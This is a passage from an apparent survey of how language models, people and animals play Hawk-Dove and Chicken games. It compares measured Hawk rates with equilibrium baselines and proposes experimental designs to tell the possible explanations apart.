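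There were exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went straight with a probability of 10% to 30% at scores below 80%. At a score of 0%, Gemini 3 Flash went straight 30% of the time and Gemma 4 31B did so every time. In the replies, Kundu and colleagues found the rationale that a completely different opponent won't choose the same action, so going straight is safe. Their equilibrium calculation assumes that a score of 0% means the players choose independently, which gives a 10% probability of going straight, whereas this rationale assumes that the score guarantees opposite choices. On this reasoning, Gemma expected the opponent to swerve, although its choices at 0% alone would make it look like the most reckless of the five models.

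The models also judged poorly whether a similarity score was meaningful. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt explained that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma recognized such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A model that plays Dove when told its opponent is similar may therefore be responding to the word "similar" rather than to evidence about what the opponent will do.

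### Roles that settle who gives way

Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge don't need a mixed strategy if both accept that whoever arrived first goes first. Arriving first doesn't change the payoffs, but both drivers can use it to decide who goes. Biologists call such a difference between players an uncorrelated asymmetry. The best-known example is ownership of a territory. Maynard Smith called the strategy "play Hawk if you are the owner and Dove if you are the intruder" Bourgeois.

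When everyone follows the rule, owners earn 4, intruders earn 0 and nobody fights. An animal that is the owner half the time averages 2, compared with 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium. An animal that always plays Hawk against this population earns 4 as an owner but −3 as an intruder, and averages 0.5. One that always plays Dove averages 1. In theory, the opposite rule, in which the intruder plays Hawk and the owner gives way, is just as stable.

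The overall Hawk rate under either rule is 50% whenever C is greater than V. An experimenter who compared this rate with the 40% baseline would conclude that the population is slightly aggressive, even though no fights occur.

The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that if opponents always have different roles, and know which role they have, no mixed strategy can be evolutionarily stable. Suppose that everyone in a Hawk-Dove population plays Hawk 40% of the time in both roles, and a mutant plays it 50% of the time as an owner and 30% as an intruder. Against residents, the mutant does as well as they do. Against another mutant, it earns 0.05 points more per meeting than a resident would, because it plays Hawk more often in the role where its opponent plays Hawk less often. The mutants therefore spread. In the game without roles, residents earned more against mutants than mutants did.

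A prompt can unintentionally create roles. The standard prompt in Kundu and colleagues' experiments numbers the players and tells the model its number. Two copies of a model could avoid a crash if both assumed that the lower-numbered player goes straight. Such a model would have a Hawk rate of 100% if tested only as the lower-numbered player and 0% if tested only as the other. Most models in the Chicken experiment stated the Nash mix instead, so they don't seem to have used the numbers this way. Experimenters could detect a model that did by reporting Hawk rates separately for each position.

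*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) covers about 53,000 games, including Chicken, between copies of the same model. When the best joint result required different actions, the copies tended to choose the same one unless something such as a player number told them apart. Knowing that they were copies could make this worse by leading both to use the same rule of thumb.

A model may look for a role when the prompt doesn't supply one. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players have to choose the same lever out of five, but each sees the levers numbered differently. If each moves to the lever the other just chose, they only swap places. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed that a player should move if the number it sees is higher than its own and otherwise stay, so that only one of them moves.

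As written, the rule usually fails. Both players start on their own lever 1, so unless they happen to match, each sees the other on a higher-numbered lever and both move. Each then sees the other on the lever it has just left, which has a lower number, so both stay. Like the owner-intruder rule, this rule uses an arbitrary difference, but it gives both players the same instruction.

Giving agents explicit roles may not be enough either. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested pairs of identical agents in a competitive task where they had to choose different targets. At a temperature of zero, the agents never completed it, even when they had the public roles of Leader and Follower, possibly because these words don't specify which target each agent should take. A role can settle a contest only if both players attach the same rule to it, and "owner" suggests such a rule more clearly than "Player 1"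 does.

### Whose stakes set the rate

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's Hawk rate makes the other player indifferent between Hawk and Dove. Suppose player 1 values the prize at V₁ and would lose C₁ if defeated in a fight, while the corresponding amounts for player 2 are V₂ and C₂. Player 2 is indifferent when player 1 plays Hawk with probability V₂/C₂, so player 1's equilibrium rate depends only on player 2's stakes. Likewise, player 2's equilibrium rate is V₁/C₁.

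If both costs are 10, player 1's prize is 8 and player 2's is 4, player 1 plays Hawk 40% of the time and player 2 plays it 80% of the time. Doubling player 1's prize from 4 to 8 doubles player 2's Hawk rate but doesn't change player 1's. It also lowers player 1's average payoff from 1.2 to 0.8, because player 1 meets a Hawk twice as often.

Attitudes work the same way. If only player 1 counts losses double, player 1 still plays Hawk 40% of the time at the mixed equilibrium, and player 2's rate falls to 25%. The earlier rates of 25% for loss aversion and 13% for concern for the other player apply only when both players share the attitude.

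In the symmetric game, the prize is worth V to both players, so raising V raises the stakes for both. The equilibrium Hawk rate goes up, but so does the Hawk rate of a player who simply finds a bigger prize more attractive. A Hawk rate that rises with V is therefore weak evidence of equilibrium reasoning.

A player that doesn't try to predict its opponent can even choose Hawk at close to the right rate. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' choices as noisy best replies to an opponent who picks each action half the time. The table applies a version of this idea to Hawk-Dove with C = 10. The player chooses Hawk with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how many more points it expects from Hawk than from Dove.

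| Prize for both players | Equilibrium Hawk rate | Noisy player's Hawk rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 38% |
| 6 | 60% | 62% |
| 8 | 80% | 82% |

No experiment of realistic size would distinguish the two columns. This noise level is a convenient choice, and others would fit less well. But an agent can clearly match V/C closely across several prizes without any equilibrium reasoning.

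Unequal prizes distinguish the noisy player from the equilibrium player. With a prize of 8 against an opponent whose prize is 4, the noisy player chooses Hawk 82% of the time and the equilibrium player 40%. With the prizes swapped, the rates are 38% and 80%. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would also distinguish them. The equilibrium rate for a prize of 40 and a cost of 100 is still 40%, but the noisy player's rate drops below 1% if its sensitivity to each point stays the same. Like the noisy player, people tend to respond to their own payoffs, as the section on randomization describes.

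### Measurements that separate the explanations

The simplest test of the first explanation is to ask the agent how likely its opponent is to play Hawk. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* cites work by de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) that distinguishes between what a model expects of its opponent, whether it makes the best reply when told how the opponent reasons, and what it chooses when left to decide for itself. An agent that plays Hawk when it expects 20% Hawk is acting on its belief, but if it still plays Hawk when it expects 60%, something else must explain the choice.

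Asking an agent what it expects its opponent to do can help explain a Hawk choice only if the agent's stated beliefs are related to its choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's play with the best replies to its own stated beliefs. In games with two actions, the best replies would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials, so its choices were mostly consistent with its stated beliefs. With three actions, the figure was 28.1%. Elicited beliefs should therefore be more useful in the basic Hawk-Dove game than in versions with more levels of escalation. Asking about beliefs may affect the choice, so some runs should leave the question out.

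With scripted opponents, the experimenter doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. The experimenter tells the agent that it faces a program that plays Hawk at a fixed rate, then varies that rate across games to find the rate at which the agent switches from Hawk to Dove.

| Agent | Hawk rate when both players are of this kind | Plays Hawk against a program whose Hawk rate is below |
|---|---|---|
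| Counts only its own points | 40% | 40% |
| Counts losses double | 25% | 25% |
| Gives half weight to the other's payoff | 13% | 13% |
| Expects the other to switch with it half the time | 13% | 40% |
| Subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff | 60% | 60% |

Playing against a fixed program separates concern for the other player from belief in similarity, which lead to the same choices when an agent plays another like it. The program won't change its strategy along with the agent, so a selfish agent has no reason to choose Dove when Hawk would earn it more points. An altruistic agent still does, provided that it cares about whoever receives the program's points. The experimenter could make the recipient clear by having the program play on behalf of a person. Adding 3 to every payoff would help distinguish loss aversion from altruism, since only an agent that treats negative numbers as losses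 would change its switching point.

The test needs to include programs with Hawk rates above and below 40%. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows how results from a single opponent can mislead. Against an opponent that chose at random, a model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time but made the best choice 87% of the time, because constant defection was the best reply and the model already favoured defection when uncertain. Similarly, an agent that always plays Hawk would look like an excellent strategist against a program that plays Hawk 10% of the time.

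At the other end of the range, against a program that plays Hawk half the time, Hawk earns 0.5 on average and Dove earns 1. An agent that understands this and still plays Hawk gives up half a point per game, on average, for the sake of fighting or beating its opponent. That is much better evidence of aggression than a high Hawk rate against an opponent whose behaviour the agent has to guess.

Unequal prizes give the players different roles, so an agent might follow the rule that the player with the larger prize plays Hawk. Its Hawk rate would then rise with its own prize, as it would if the agent simply responded to that prize. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by keeping the opponent's prize at 4 and raising the agent's from 6 to 8. An agent following the rule plays Hawk every time in both cases, and an agent at the mixed equilibrium stays at 40%. One that simply responds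 to its own prize plays Hawk more often when the prize is 8.

Finally, the experimenter can change only what the prompt says about the opponent's identity, describing it as a copy of the agent, a different model or a person. Kundu and colleagues cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason in the same way, rather than on whether it was the same model. The experimenter should therefore vary the opponent's identity and its similarity of reasoning separately. The prompt should also include a similarity score described as random, because a model that plays Dove in response to that score is not reasoning about what a copy would do.

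## How people and animals play

If people and animals rarely play Hawk at the equilibrium rate, a language model that also misses it is not unusual. In one laboratory experiment, people played Hawk at a rate within a few percentage points of the equilibrium, V/C, but they could watch their opponents continuously and switch actions at any time. People who choose without any feedback fit the theory less well.

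### One population or two

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), 94 undergraduates played the game in eight sessions, usually with 12 players each. Two Hawks got 0 points each, a Hawk that met a Dove got 15 and the Dove got 3, and two Doves got 9 each. This is the standard game with V = 12, C = 18 and 3 points added to every payoff, so the baseline Hawk rate is two-thirds. At that rate players average 5 points, compared with 9 if everyone played Dove.

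Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds, and play was continuous rather than in rounds. At the start of each period, a computer randomly assigned every player an action, labelled A or B on the screen. Players could then switch at any moment, while their screens showed what their opponents were doing and how many points they were earning. A player's score for the period was their average payoff.

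The experiment compared two ways of matching the players. In the one-population periods, each player faced all 11 others at once and earned the average payoff against them. In the two-population periods, the players belonged to two groups of six, and each faced only the six in the other group. Every session used one method for ten periods and then the other for ten, and the experimenters never told the players which one was in use.

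The two protocols have the same payoffs but lead to different predictions. If a share q of a player's opponents choose Hawk, Hawk earns 15 − 15q and Dove earns 9 − 6q, so Hawk is better when q is below two-thirds. In a single population, this pulls the Hawk rate back to the baseline. With two groups, too many Hawks in one group change the incentives only in the other.

Suppose five of the six players in group 1 choose Hawk and three of the six in group 2 do. Players in group 2 would earn 2.5 from Hawk and 4 from Dove, so the three playing Hawk have a reason to switch to Dove. Players in group 1 would earn 7.5 from Hawk and 6 from Dove, so the one playing Dove has a reason to switch to Hawk. If everyone keeps following these incentives, group 1 ends up always playing Hawk and earning 15, while group 2 always plays Dove and earns 3. This unequal outcome is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

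The table compares the predictions with the estimates for the end of a period. The last row gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk rate of all players | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the two groups' Hawk rates | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
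| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

(The groups had no meaning in the one-population periods. The predicted gap of 21 points is what chance alone would produce between two sets of six players.)

With one population, the Hawk rate reached two-thirds within a few seconds and stayed close to it. With two populations, the rate jumped to two-thirds or above and then fell for the rest of the period, while the groups diverged to about 88% Hawk in one and 28% in the other by the end. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the early jump was a kind of vendetta between the groups, which later faded.

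The random starting actions partly determined which group became the Hawks. Sometimes these actions put the two groups on opposite sides of the two-thirds line. When the group that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period started above the line, it finished as the more hawkish group again in 17 of 19 periods. When it started below the line, it did so in only 9 of 20.

The payoff matrix alone therefore doesn't determine the expected Hawk rate. In the previous section, roles such as owner and intruder made the mixed equilibrium unstable, but the players knew their roles. Here the players didn't know that there were two groups, and responding to their payoffs was enough to separate them, so the same person could look aggressive in one group and timid in the other.

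This matters for experiments in which one language model plays only against another. If both models adjust to what they observe over many rounds, the two-population prediction applies, and one model might approach a Hawk rate of 100% while the other approaches 0%, so comparing either rate with V/C would be a mistake. Drawing opponents at random from a single pool is closer to the one-population design, but there is no reason to expect models that learn nothing between games to converge under either protocol.

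Even when the group matched the baseline, few individuals seem to have mixed Hawk and Dove in the equilibrium proportions. Oprea and colleagues found that players tended to specialize in one action. In the one-population periods, only about 60% of players were using the action with the higher payoff at any moment, probably because the two payoffs were almost equal.

### Play in separate rounds

Convergence is much weaker when people choose simultaneously over a limited number of rounds. Oprea and colleagues describe a experiment published by Friedman in 1996, in which people played the same game for 10 to 16 consecutive rounds. In single populations, play came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven-eighths of cases, but within one player in fewer than a third of cases. With two populations, play came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases and stayed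 within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81%.

Friedman also found that "Kantian" behaviour, roughly acting as one would want everyone to act, was more likely in populations of fewer than six. Most tests of language models involve only two players, so the theory for large populations may predict their results poorly, even if the models learn as people do.

More rounds might have moved Friedman's two-population groups towards a pure equilibrium. However, *Stable Mixing in Hawk-Dove Games* proves that two populations can settle on a mixture if their members occasionally revise their actions based on payoffs from a few past encounters. The prediction therefore depends on how players learn as well as whom they meet.

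In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had people play Chicken repeatedly against changing opponents. The payoffs were 9, 7, 3 and 0, which give the same 40% baseline as the example with V = 4 and C = 10. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that the mixed equilibrium described play fairly well when the players received no advice.

In half of the rounds, each player received a private recommendation to go straight or swerve. The players knew how often each pair of recommendations would come up. Under one scheme, one player was always told to go straight and the other to swerve, with each equally likely to get either recommendation. Players who obey it average 6 points, compared with 5.4 at the mixed equilibrium, and neither gains by disobeying alone. Under another scheme, both players were told to swerve in 80% of cases. Players would average 6.8 points if everyone obeyed,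 but a player told to swerve would then do better by going straight.

People followed the first scheme more often than the second, even though the second would have paid more. They were also less likely to follow a scheme that sometimes told both players to go straight and would have paid only 4.8. So people used an outside signal to decide who should give way mainly when it raised their earnings and they had no incentive to ignore it. The game's payoffs never changed, but the first scheme would produce a Hawk rate of 50% if everyone obeyed.

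Repeated play can also lead people away from the mixed equilibrium when nobody advises them. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) found that players of Chicken came close to the unequal pure equilibrium in some versions of the experiment and colluded in others.

### Choices without feedback

The theory of convergence predicts what a group does after its members have learned from their payoffs, not what anyone chooses first. The experiment by Oprea and colleagues doesn't show people's first choices either, because the computer chose the starting actions. A one-shot prompt to a language model is more like asking a person to choose before seeing any results.

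In *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game* (Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram, 2008), 94 students in Bari played in pairs for 20,000 lire. Two Doves would split the money equally, a Hawk would take three-quarters if the other played Dove, and two Hawks would get nothing. Each student first stated a probability of playing Hawk, without knowing anything about the other player's choice. The baseline for this probability is 50%.

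Only five students chose 50%, while 41 chose 0%, 24 chose 100%, and 24 chose some other mixture. Those last 24 would have had to average 85% for the overall average to reach 50%. A statistical test confirmed that the students favoured Dove. The comparison with the baseline is only approximate, because the probability each student stated didn't directly determine their earnings. A computer combined it with their answers to a second question and simulated a long exchange of replies to find each student's final action.

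The second question was what each student would do if they knew the other student's action. Against a Hawk, 83% favoured Dove, and against a Dove, 61% favoured Hawk. The opposite of whatever the other student did, which earns the most money, was favoured by 53%, while 30% favoured Dove in both cases. Only 6%, or about six students, favoured Hawk in both.

At least 18 of the 24 students who initially committed to Hawk were therefore not determined to play it against everyone. Most of them probably expected the other student to give way. A person's first choice of Hawk, like a language model's, is weak evidence of a preference for conflict.

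Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, tested whether people respond to changes in the payoffs when they get no feedback. They gave 49 men 12 versions of the game. Two Hawks each got 0, and a Hawk that met a Dove got 200 while the Dove got 50. The payoff to each of two Doves rose from 60 to 170 in steps of 10 across the versions, which lowers the baseline Hawk rate from 74% to 38%.

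The men played Hawk less often as the payoff for two Doves rose, and they expected their opponents to do the same. Their stated probability that the opponent would choose Hawk fell by about four percentage points with each step, while the baseline fell by about three on average. They seem to have understood that a higher payoff for two Doves should make people play Hawk less.

Their choices fit the theory less well. Overall, men who expected Hawk were more likely to choose Hawk, although the best reply to Hawk is Dove. About half of the men had taken a drink that reduces the brain's production of serotonin, and this pattern appeared mainly in that group. Among the men who took a placebo, expectations had no clear effect on choices. The men also stated their expectations after making all their choices, so some may have picked expectations that justified those choices.

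Most of the students in Bari chose the best reply when they were told the other player's action, but neither group in Bengart and colleagues' experiment clearly did so when they had to guess it. A language model that responds sensibly to a known action but fails to act on its own guess about an unknown one would behave much like these people. To tell whether the model's one-shot Hawk rate is unusual, an experimenter needs to compare it with the rate among people who saw the same payoffs and had equally little feedback.

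### Animals that assess their opponents

Animals can come close to equilibrium in simple repeated games. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, two chimpanzees each picked one of two boxes on a touch panel. One won if they picked the same box, and the other won if they didn't. In theory, the first should choose each box half the time even if its own payoffs change, and on average the chimpanzees in that role came close to this. But the game had no option to back down from a fight, and the chimpanzees could not get hurt playing it.

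Injury in a real fight depends on the animals' weapons and strength, which natural selection can also change. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, let fighting ability evolve alongside the probability of playing Hawk. An animal's ability affects its chance of winning and how badly it is hurt if it loses. Evolution need not make fights less harmful, although the researchers had expected it to. Whenever all the animals in a population have the same ability and their behaviour has had time to adjust, the probability of playing Hawk is still V/C, so animals fight less often when fights are more dangerous. A species with weak weapons may therefore play Hawk much more often than one with deadly weapons, although both are at equilibrium.

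Animals in that model don't adjust their behaviour to the ability of each rival, but real animals often do. In the cichlid fights that Lorenz described, a fish can learn more about its rival at each step before the risk increases. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, write that models in which animals assess their rivals describe animal conflict far better than models without assessment. Animals may get this information from signals, past fights or ownership of a territory, although the paper's own model leaves out ownership.

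Unequal strength changes what each animal can expect from a fight. With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal that wins with probability p expects 4p − 10(1 − p), or 14p − 10. This is −3 at even odds but positive when p is above 5/7. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, as in one of the formulas Hall and colleagues give, an animal more than 2.5 times as strong as its rival should play Hawk even if it is certain that the rival will too. The weaker animal should then always play Dove, so the V/C mix no longer predicts how either will behave.

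Hall and colleagues simulated pairs of animals that meet repeatedly. When the animals knew their chances of winning from the start, dominance was stable in most situations, with one animal taking the food and the other giving way. Sharing was stable only when the animals lost little by fighting and were about equally strong. When animals lose more by fighting, they also lose more by punishing a partner that stops sharing, so more harmful fights don't encourage sharing as one might expect.

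When the animals could learn their chances of winning only by fighting, each revised its estimate after every fight. An animal that starts by treating every chance of winning as equally likely has an estimate of one-half. A loss lowers this to one-third, and a second loss to one-quarter. Animals using the most successful strategies fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. How long they fought depended on how harmful fighting was and how much they differed in strength.

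Two animals may both play Hawk repeatedly in their early meetings while they find out who is stronger. If one becomes dominant, it plays Hawk at every later meeting and the other plays Dove, so the pair's Hawk rate settles at 50% whatever V/C is. The measured Hawk rate therefore depends on how many of the early meetings an observer includes.

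## Language models in bare payoff games

In a bare payoff game, the prompt gives the model rules, payoffs and two options with meaningless labels, but no story about drivers or animals. This is the most direct test of whether a model's Hawk rate follows the payoffs. The rate should fall when only the penalty for fighting rises, and stay the same when the experimenter multiplies every payoff by the same number.

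Some of these experiments are very large, but most of them don't report both a Hawk rate and the payoffs behind it.

### Chicken in a battery of 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports the experiment with the most models, in which 25 models from seven developers made 826,990 decisions. The games include Chicken and a high-stakes version with a larger penalty for collision. Each prompt describes the payoffs in sentences, gives the number of rounds and lists every earlier round. Random letters such as J and F stand for the options, which appear in random order, so a preference for one letter or for the first option should average out.

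Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, copies of themselves and simple programs, five times per pairing. Nine frontier models played only against the programs, once per program.

For Chicken, the study reports an index of risk-taking, which is the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option. The index was below 9% for 20 of the 25 models, so most of them rarely played Hawk. The study suggests that this is because training penalises extreme outputs. The payoffs could explain the result just as well, but the study doesn't give them for either of its versions of Chicken, so the index has no baseline. A rate of 8% would be close to the baseline in Kundu and colleagues' Chicken (10%) but far below the one in Duffy and Feltovich's (40%).

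The study also doesn't report separate rates for the two versions, so it doesn't show whether models played Hawk less often when a collision carried a larger penalty, or by how much. The raw data are public, so anyone could make the comparison, but the low rates would make any drop hard to detect. Reliably detecting a drop from 5% to 1% takes about 280 independent decisions in each version. A frontier model made about 70 (ten rounds against each of seven programs), and rounds against the same program aren't independent.

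The index does show that a model can defect often in other games while rarely playing Hawk. Seventeen of the 25 models cooperated less than half the time in the ten games that the study classes as cooperation games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games. Only five of the 25 had a risk-taking index of 9% or more, so at least 12 of the 17 gave way almost every time in Chicken. These results are consistent because defecting always gives a player the higher payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but playing Hawk doesn't always do so in Chicken.

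### Providers, generations and opponents

Models from different providers differed much more in the cooperation games than in Chicken. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash.

These trends are less regular than they look. OpenAI's decline occurs in its small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. One model's cooperation rate seems to be a poor guide to its successor's.

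The models also didn't all face the same opponents, a problem that would affect comparisons of Hawk rates in any repeated game. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37%. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's only 50%. Both models nearly always defected after an opponent defected. If Opus had met as many defections as Haiku and responded the same way, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time, narrowing the gap between the two models from 31 percentage points to 12.

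(Some of the difference in opponents is the models' own doing, since cooperating with a program that copies your last move makes it cooperate. The calculation is a rough correction.)

The total also doesn't show when a model defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. The study interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. Chicken would be a useful comparison, because whether a selfish player should play Hawk in the last round depends on what the opponent is about to do.

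### A costlier crash and bigger numbers

Even if Hawk rates had fallen in the high-stakes version, the cause would have been unclear. Kundu and colleagues' payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10 give a baseline of 10%. Changing only the crash payoff from −10 to −100 lowers the baseline to 1%. Multiplying all four payoffs by ten also makes the crash worth −100 but leaves the baseline at 10%.

An experiment that increases the penalty for a crash, when both players choose Hawk, needs a second condition in which every payoff grows by the same factor. A model that simply avoids large negative numbers would play Hawk less often in both conditions, while one that computes the equilibrium would do so only when the crash penalty alone increases.

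The evidence on multiplied payoffs comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma and is mixed. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested barely reacted, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites a 2026 paper, *More at stake*, as finding that models' cooperation varies with the stakes.

### Copies that meet once

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested thirteen models in one-shot games, so history could not complicate the results as it does in repeated games. Each model played copies of itself without exchanging messages. Each copy was told that the other player ran the same model, shown the payoff table, and instructed to maximize its own reward. It replied with a probability for every action, and the researchers computed the expected joint payoff from the two replies.

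They report a score instead of a Hawk rate. Zero means that the two copies together earned what they would at the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 means the best possible joint payoff, and −1 the worst. In the standard game with V = 4 and C = 10, two copies that play Hawk at the same rate would score as follows:

| Hawk rate of both copies | Joint payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.75 |
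| 40% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 58% | 0.6 | −0.21 |
| 100% | −6 | −1 |

Most of the 11 open-weight models scored near zero in Chicken, and the lowest scored −0.21. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B at 0.76 and DeepSeek-R1 14B at 0.53. The two hosted frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had strongly positive scores, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.86 or higher. Size didn't explain the differences among the open-weight models.

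The Chicken scores in the table are averages over games with two to ten actions, so most of the results behind them don't come from the two-action game. A score near zero can also be an average of very good and very bad results. We therefore can't safely conclude from the scores that most open-weight models found the equilibrium, or that the hosted models almost always played Dove.

The hosted models' scores are ambiguous for a different reason. GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well in anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions. That would be very unlikely if both copies chose their actions with the same probabilities. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and the model may have used these positions to assign roles. If it did the same in Chicken, one copy went straight while the other swerved, and its Hawk rate was near 50%. In the standard game, a Hawk and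 a Dove earn the same total as two Doves, so it is impossible to tell from a joint score whether the players agreed to take different roles or both showed restraint.

### One family, opposite choices

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) report Hawk rates in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, a study of whether a company that owns several models could gain by choosing which one to send into a given game. Ten open-weight models played each other in single rounds of five games, including Chicken, with 300 plays per pairing. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B went straight, the Hawk move, in 96% of its Chicken rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

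The paper doesn't print the Chicken payoffs, but the scores narrow them down if the scale runs from 0 for a crash, the worst payoff, to 100 for going straight while the opponent swerves, the best. Granite 4.1 3B always swerved and averaged 87.5. A player who swerves can't score higher when the opponent goes straight than when the opponent also swerves, so two players who both swerve must get at least 87.5 each. Going straight against an opponent who swerves therefore gains at most 12.5 points, while swerving avoids a far larger loss if the opponent goes straight.

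Kundu and colleagues' matrix fits these scores well. On the same scale, it gives each player 91 if both swerve and gives 82 to a player who swerves alone. With this matrix, the baseline would be about 10%. Granite 4.1 8B would be at almost ten times that, and the other two models in its family would be at zero.

Going straight also scored poorly against these opponents. Granite 4.1 8B averaged 69.6, much less than the models that always swerved. Hawk and Dove earn the same at equilibrium, so Granite's opponents must on average have gone straight more often than the baseline.

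Granite 4.1 8B's 96% Hawk rate would indicate aggression if the model had information about its opponents and went straight anyway. But each play was a separate single round, so it had no chance to learn that others weren't swerving. A prediction that everyone would swerve would produce roughly the same Hawk rate. Mammadli and colleagues call the rate "risk appetite", which is also only one possible explanation.

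Sample size also matters. The share of detectable differences between models stopped growing at around 150 plays per pairing. This is a good reason to be wary of the frontier models' results in the 38-game battery, where they played only once per program.

### Changing the prize while the cost stays fixed

The most direct test of the baseline is to change V/C and check whether the Hawk rate follows. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as part of a larger project, reported in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They repeated, with language models, an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played one-shot games on tablets. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points (R) and mutual defection 5 (P). The payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) ranged from 5 to 15, and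 the payoff for cooperating against a defector (S) from 0 to 10, giving 121 games.

Twenty of these are Snowdrift games, with T between 11 and 15 and S between 6 and 9. Their baselines run from 20% to 83%. Four of them are exactly the standard Hawk-Dove game with C = 10 and the same number added to every payoff:

| T | R | S | P | V | C | Baseline Hawk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
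| 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

(Subtracting 8 from the payoffs in the second row gives 4, 2, 0 and −3, the example used throughout the earlier sections.)

Three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, played every game 20 times, with A and B as the options. The results appear as colour maps, so there are no exact Hawk rates to compare with the table. According to the description of its map, Llama defected more as T rose with S held fixed, and cooperated more as S rose with T held fixed. Both changes are in the direction the baseline predicts.

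The size of the changes fits the mixed equilibrium less well. Llama's map has sharp boundaries where the equilibrium predicts a smooth gradient. Llama cooperated much less once T exceeded R, as T does in all 20 Snowdrift games, and its choices seem to have depended more on whether T was larger than R than on how much larger it was. Mistral's choices also split along the line where T equals R.

Qwen came closest to the Nash prediction over the whole grid, with a correlation of 0.93 and a mean squared difference of 0.036. However, most of the 121 games don't require mixing. A player who always played Hawk in the 20 Snowdrift games and matched the prediction in the other 101 would have a mean squared difference of 0.040. Qwen's overall fit is therefore good evidence that it recognizes a dominant action, but weak evidence that it adjusts its Hawk rate to V/C.

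#### What the human data look like

Llama's choices were closer to the human data than to the Nash prediction, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.77. How well people themselves follow the baseline therefore matters for interpreting the result. The original researchers had sorted their participants into five types, each with a simple rule:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when | Choice in Snowdrift |
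|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S ≥ T | Hawk |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P | Dove |
| Optimist | 20% | R > T | Hawk |
| Trustful | 17% | always | Dove |
| Undefined | 12% | no consistent rule | either |

If the undefined players choose at random, these rules imply a Hawk rate of 56% in every Snowdrift game, whatever the prize and the cost. The theoretical baseline averages 54% over the 20 games. The average Hawk rate would therefore almost match theory, even though people don't respond to V/C within these games.

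The rules are a simplification, and real participants may well have responded a little. But the example shows why a Hawk rate from a single matrix, or an average over many, can't establish that anyone is following the equilibrium. The slope, meaning how much the Hawk rate changes with the payoffs, also has to match. With 20 plays per game, chance alone can move a rate of 50% by up to about 22 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a baseline of 20% from one of 80%, but not to measure the slope well.

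#### How much the prompt contributed

Llama's human-like pattern appeared only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues had extensively reworked the procedure. When they asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. The pattern emerged in steps as they asked for a long answer, guided the model through the reasoning, and finally used Qwen to discard replies with mathematical errors or contradictions. They also revised the instructions until the models gave plausible answers that fitted the payoffs.

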